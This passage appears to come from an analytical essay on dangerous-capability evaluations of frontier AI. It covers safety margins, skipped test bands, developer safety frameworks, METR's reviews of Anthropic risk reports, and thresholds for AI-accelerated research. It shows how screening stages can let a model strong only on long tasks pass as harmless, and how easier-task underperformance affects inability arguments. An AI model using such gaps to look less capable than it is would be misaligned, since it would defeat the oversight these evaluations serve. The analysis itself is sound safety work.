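The more harm a missed capability could cause, the further below the threshold the model's estimated ability has to be. *Safety Cases* calls this distance a margin of safety and suggests measuring it with component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task.

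In the example suite, a model reaches the threshold at an ability of 1.70, where it would solve 10% of band D. If the evaluator's uncertainty about ability is normally distributed, the required margin is the standard deviation of that uncertainty multiplied by a factor that depends on $p^*$. Running only bands A to C gives a standard deviation of 0.52 if the curve is right. If ability on long tasks can depart from the curve, with a standard deviation of 1, the total rises to 1.13. As before, needless safeguards cost $1 million.

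| Cost of a missed capability | Add safeguards above | Margin if the curve holds | Margin if long-task ability can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $9 million | 10% | 0.67 | 1.44 |
| $99 million | 1% | 1.21 | 2.62 |

A model that performs as predicted has an ability of zero, so its margin is 1.70, which is enough in every case except the last. The last case requires 2.62. To meet that without running band D, the model would have to do worse than predicted on the easier tasks, solving about 48% of band B and 7% of band C instead of 70% and 15%. Otherwise, the evaluator has to show that long-task ability stays closer to the curve, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 or less.

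The margin must also allow for improvements after testing. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds partly because attackers may have better scaffolds or training data that they keep secret. Ge and colleagues estimate that one change of scaffold raised ability by 1.48 units. A similar gain here would reduce the margin from 1.70 to 0.22, which is too little even when a missed capability costs only $9 million.

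A test suite may be too easy to show where the most capable models start to fail. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly always solved even the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, so the suite could not show how quickly their reliability would fall on longer tasks.

### What the savings can buy

Skipping band D leaves $10,000 for other work, some of which could strengthen the inability argument more than ten failures on band D would. Suppose the current scaffold achieves only a fifth of the model's true success rate on band D. Ten failures in ten attempts would then favour the harmless hypothesis by 1.18 to 1. If $5,000 of engineering could fix the scaffold, the remaining $5,000 would pay for five attempts, and five failures would favour that hypothesis by 1.53 to 1. The improved scaffold would also make the results on the other three bands more trustworthy.

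The money could instead pay for new tasks that match the threat more closely. CSIS compares an attacker's progress to climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. A state or criminal group already has many of the rungs, such as money, expertise and access, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. If band D mostly tests things the attacker can already do, running it provides little evidence about the danger AI adds. A short task that tests the step the attacker is missing could provide more.

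These are good reasons to skip particular tasks, provided the evaluator spends the money on the alternatives. A safety case that leaves out band D for these reasons should state what the evaluator spent the money on instead and how the results changed the estimate of the model's ability.

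## Skipped tasks in developers' thresholds and outside reviews

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which dangerous-capability tests to run before releasing a model. They follow their own safety policies, and in the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice take on additional requirements. The policies and the code leave considerable room to skip expensive tests. They are also harder to apply now that the strongest models pass most of the tests that once showed what models couldn't do.

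### How the frameworks choose tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't name any test the company must run. Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It commits instead to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The company could therefore skip its equivalent of band D without breaking the policy, as long as it believed the remaining evidence supported its conclusion. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

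The policy was stricter until October 2024, when Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It made this change because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also stopped requiring a full assessment every three months, because that schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of well. The new interval was six months' worth of improvements after training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency. Anthropic also removed a fixed sixfold safety buffer because it did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to set one precisely.

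A fixed list of tests goes out of date, and a developer might keep paying to run tests that every new model passes. But a fixed list prevents the developer from dropping a test after guessing its result.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a risk report every three to six months instead of a full assessment for each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It can also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. These rules all require the company to judge how capable or risky a model is before deciding how thoroughly to examine it.

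OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets out two stages of testing. Automated "Scalable Evaluations" come first, and the safety advisory group can then ask for "Deep Dives", such as testing by human experts, if it needs more evidence. Google DeepMind's framework used "early warning evaluations" in 2025, each with an alert threshold. DeepMind sets the threshold low enough to trigger an alert if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests.

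Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points they define, such as an amount of training compute, and look more closely if the results warrant it. A full risk assessment requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". But a company doesn't need independent outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks.

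A cheap first stage works well if danger shows up in the cheap tests. Suppose the evaluator of the example suite runs bands A to C and goes on to band D only if the model solves at least three of the ten tasks in band C:

| True nature of the model | Chance of solving each band C task | Chance that the evaluator runs band D |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 15% | 18% |
| Dangerous, follows the curve | 49% | 94% |
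| Dangerous only on long tasks | 15% | 18% |

This rule cuts the average cost of testing a harmless model from $11,720 to about $3,500. It sends nearly every dangerous model that follows the curve to the expensive tests, but treats a long-task specialist like a harmless model. The specialist would also tend to meet a "similarly safe" condition based on lightweight benchmarks, because it would score the same as a safe model on short tasks. Sending a random fifth of the models that fail the screen to band D would cost about $1,600 more per harmless model and raise the specialist's chance of reaching the band from 18% to 34%.

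Disclosure rules could make up for some of this freedom. Anthropic's policy requires it to report its evaluations and their results for each model a risk report covers, and to disclose every redaction in the public version. But the policy doesn't require it to list the tests it considered and did not run, so readers won't know if it skipped a range of tasks. The EU code requires companies to describe the evaluations they ran in a report to the EU's AI Office, and to explain any decision not to use outside evaluators.

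### Skips that developers have disclosed

Developers who disclose that they skipped tests usually say the model isn't much more capable than its predecessor. In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 with an addendum to the system card for Opus 4. A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so its policy at the time did not require a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran a smaller set of tests anyway and kept the same safeguards.

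That was a fairly safe way to save money. Opus 4 already had stronger safeguards, which would still have covered Opus 4.1 if its capabilities had been somewhat underestimated. The same reasoning would have been much riskier if the earlier model had been released without safeguards because it had failed the hard tests, since a new model can pass tests its predecessor failed. On AISI's hardest cyber range, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but its successor succeeded in every run it finished.

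OpenAI published no system card when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Outsiders can't check that claim without the results the card would have contained.

### When models pass most of the tasks

Different tasks are worth skipping when the model is stronger. If a new model solves 80% of band D, the curve predicts that it will solve 97% of band C and more than 99% of bands A and B, so the results on those 30 tasks are almost certain in advance. Skipping all 30 raises the standard error of the ability estimate only from 0.73 to 0.79.

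Easy tasks become the obvious ones to skip, but skipping them saves much less money than skipping band D did. They make up three-quarters of the suite but cost only $1,720, and the evaluator still has to pay $10,000 for the rest. The larger saving may be in staff time, because someone has to repair broken tasks and check suspicious successes whatever the attempts cost. A few easy tasks are still worth running, since a failure on one probably means something is wrong with the scaffold.

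The evaluator also loses the upper bound, because only failures can provide one. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate after ten attempts in band D. The last column extends it to tasks eight times as long, which would take a person about two months. This extension assumes that the same curve applies and that difficulty increases as much from band D to these tasks as it does from band C to band D.

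| Successes in ten attempts | Upper bound on band D | Upper bound on tasks eight times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 4% |
| 2 | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 78% | 29% |
| 8 | 96% | 75% |
| 10 | none | none |

Ten successes wouldn't distinguish a model that had only just mastered band D from one that could complete far longer projects, and neither would repeating the tasks. The evaluator needs new tasks that the weaker model would fail.

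In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved most of it. The suite had 19 software tasks that would take humans more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. If those 19 were a random sample of such tasks, Opus 4.6 could plausibly solve as many as 89% of all such tasks at least occasionally, even though it left five of the 19 unsolved.

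This also made trends harder to read. Understanding AI pointed out that without an upper bound on Opus 4.6's time horizon, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. The next model to reach this limit was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR placed "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to The Decoder. METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

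Writing harder tasks costs far more than running the existing ones. If an evaluator wants 50 new 32-hour tasks and has two people complete each one to measure how long it takes, those attempts alone require 3,200 hours of skilled work. The bill could easily exceed $1 million. The work also takes months, so models may start passing the tasks before the suite is ready.

Evaluators can also look for failures in work that requires judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these produce some of the failures that the coding tasks no longer do. But people have to grade the work, which limits how many attempts an evaluator can run, and a failure to write a useful evaluation is weak evidence about whether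 a model can break into a network.

### Sixteen researchers in place of a test

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Its tests could rule this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 did too well on them for Anthropic to rule it out again that way. Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who answered that the model could not do the job.

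Anthropic argued in its risk report that month that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Most of the tests of autonomy had saturated, and one person in the survey had never directly answered a key question. On the accompanying page, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

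A survey does have advantages over a task suite. Researchers who use a model every day see how it handles vague instructions, long projects and its own mistakes, which are hard to test with automatically checked tasks. They may also notice when a model with excellent scores is of little use in practice.

The survey measured opinion at Anthropic, but the company wanted to know about the model. The small number of respondents is less of a problem. If the 16 were a random sample, their unanimous "no" puts a 95% upper bound of 17% on the share of similar researchers who would say "yes".

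The answers are stronger evidence about the model if the researchers' mistakes are independent. Suppose everyone says "no" to a model below the threshold, and each researcher has a 50% chance of recognising a model above it. If they judge independently, 16 "no" answers favour the hypothesis that the model is below the threshold by 65,536 to 1. If they all share one impression, such as that the model still needs too much supervision, the ratio is only 2 to 1. Colleagues who use the same tools and discuss the same model are probably closer to the second case. They also work for a company with a strong commercial interest in the answer. There was also no positive control, because nobody had asked these questions about a model known to be above the threshold.

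Anthropic's current policy no longer contains the entry-level threshold. Its first test for automated AI research is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This threshold is much higher and easier to rule out with confidence, but it gives less warning. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

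### METR's test of Claude Mythos 5

In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran only 38 of its hardest software tasks, leaving out easier ones as saturation suggests. Some of the tasks were based on research and development. METR also used evidence that did not come from testing Mythos 5: background information about trends and earlier models, mostly from its own recent report on frontier risks, and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

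If Mythos 5 had failed all 38 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate on such tasks would have been 7.6%. Instead, it generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and METR could not establish a bound. METR did not publish the number of successes. For comparison, 19 successes in 38 would have given an upper bound of 64%.

METR still learned something from how the model failed. Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These weaknesses matter for a claim about research, because even a skilled programmer will make little progress if they spend weeks pursuing the wrong measure. But METR observed them in only a few attempts, and did not estimate how often a better scaffold or clearer instructions would have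 prevented them.

METR relied on the trend in earlier progress to fill the gap. Its results were "consistent with" an advance roughly in line with that trend, and Anthropic's extra information suggested the same. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably" automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

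The conclusion is careful, but the trend supports it less than it first appears to. Without an upper bound, the same results would also be consistent with an advance well above the trend. The conclusion therefore relied on the trend to rule out such an advance, which failures on hard tasks would otherwise have done. It was also an awkward time to rely on a trend, because METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving much faster since October 2025.

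METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 that September went further in this direction. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this judgment mainly on one task, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, and a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but it was uncertain. METR was not paid for the work. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

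Information from a developer can be better evidence than ten more failed tasks, since the developer knows how its staff use the model and how its own tests turned out. But the developer chooses much of what it shares. An outside evaluator who has skipped the hard tasks or run out of them has fewer results of its own to compare with the developer's account.

### Measuring the pace of research

Anthropic's second test for automated research does not depend on whether a model can do particular tasks. It asks whether AI progress has dramatically accelerated. Under the July policy, this has happened if three conditions hold:

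1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
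3. Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

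In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

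The report still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with noticeably less confidence, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best task-based evaluations had saturated.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR called the early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

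These positions are compatible. If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 10% and the evaluator has no other information, there is a 44% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. "Probably not crossed" and "plausibly crossed" both fit that figure. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower the chance, but perhaps not to the 10% or 1% at which safeguards were warranted in the earlier examples. When missing a danger is much worse than taking needless precautions, the evaluator can't decide what to do just from knowing whether the probability is above or below 50%.

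On the same day, METR published a broader study of the period up to October. Progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the study and the policy's wording that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

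Cotra also estimated how much researchers' work would have to speed up for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guessed that the current speed-up is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The two figures are strikingly close, but the calculation is rough and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

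Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

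A threshold based on the pace of progress still requires hard tasks. An index built from benchmarks can record a large improvement only if some of its tests are difficult enough to show it. If the latest models pass nearly everything, or if evaluators skip the hardest tests, the index may miss the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. The choice of tests can change the result considerably even for one model. Anthropic's switch from 25 evaluations to 11 lowered an outside estimate of Opus 4.7's time horizon by almost a fifth.

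### Treating a threshold as crossed

A developer can act as though a capability is present instead of proving that it is absent. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not determined that the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule out that it did. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

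In a November 10, 2026 filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had determined that it met its threshold for automated research. It made this determination "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

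The case for relying on expectations is that test results arrive late. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic's filings suggest that this is a problem in practice. On October 26, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

Adding safeguards early can also make expensive tests unnecessary. In the earlier example where missing safeguards would cost $99 million, the evaluator should add them at a 5% probability of danger, and ten failures on band D would not change that decision. A developer could then skip the band and spend the $10,000 on testing whether the safeguards work. It would still need hard tasks to find out when the model approaches the next threshold, or to justify removing the safeguards later.

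Precaution only reduces risk if something follows from it. Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats
- examine its models systematically for dangerous goals
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programmes

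The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

A determination based on forecasts is also difficult to challenge. The filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that redactions prevented it from discussing. This matters less when a company errs on the side of caution, but a company could also use such forecasts to conclude that it is back below the threshold.

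It is also unclear whether the determination triggers the policy's strongest check, a full outside review. Anthropic must obtain one whenever a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If only future models cross that threshold, Anthropic could argue that none of its current models qualifies. Its next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.
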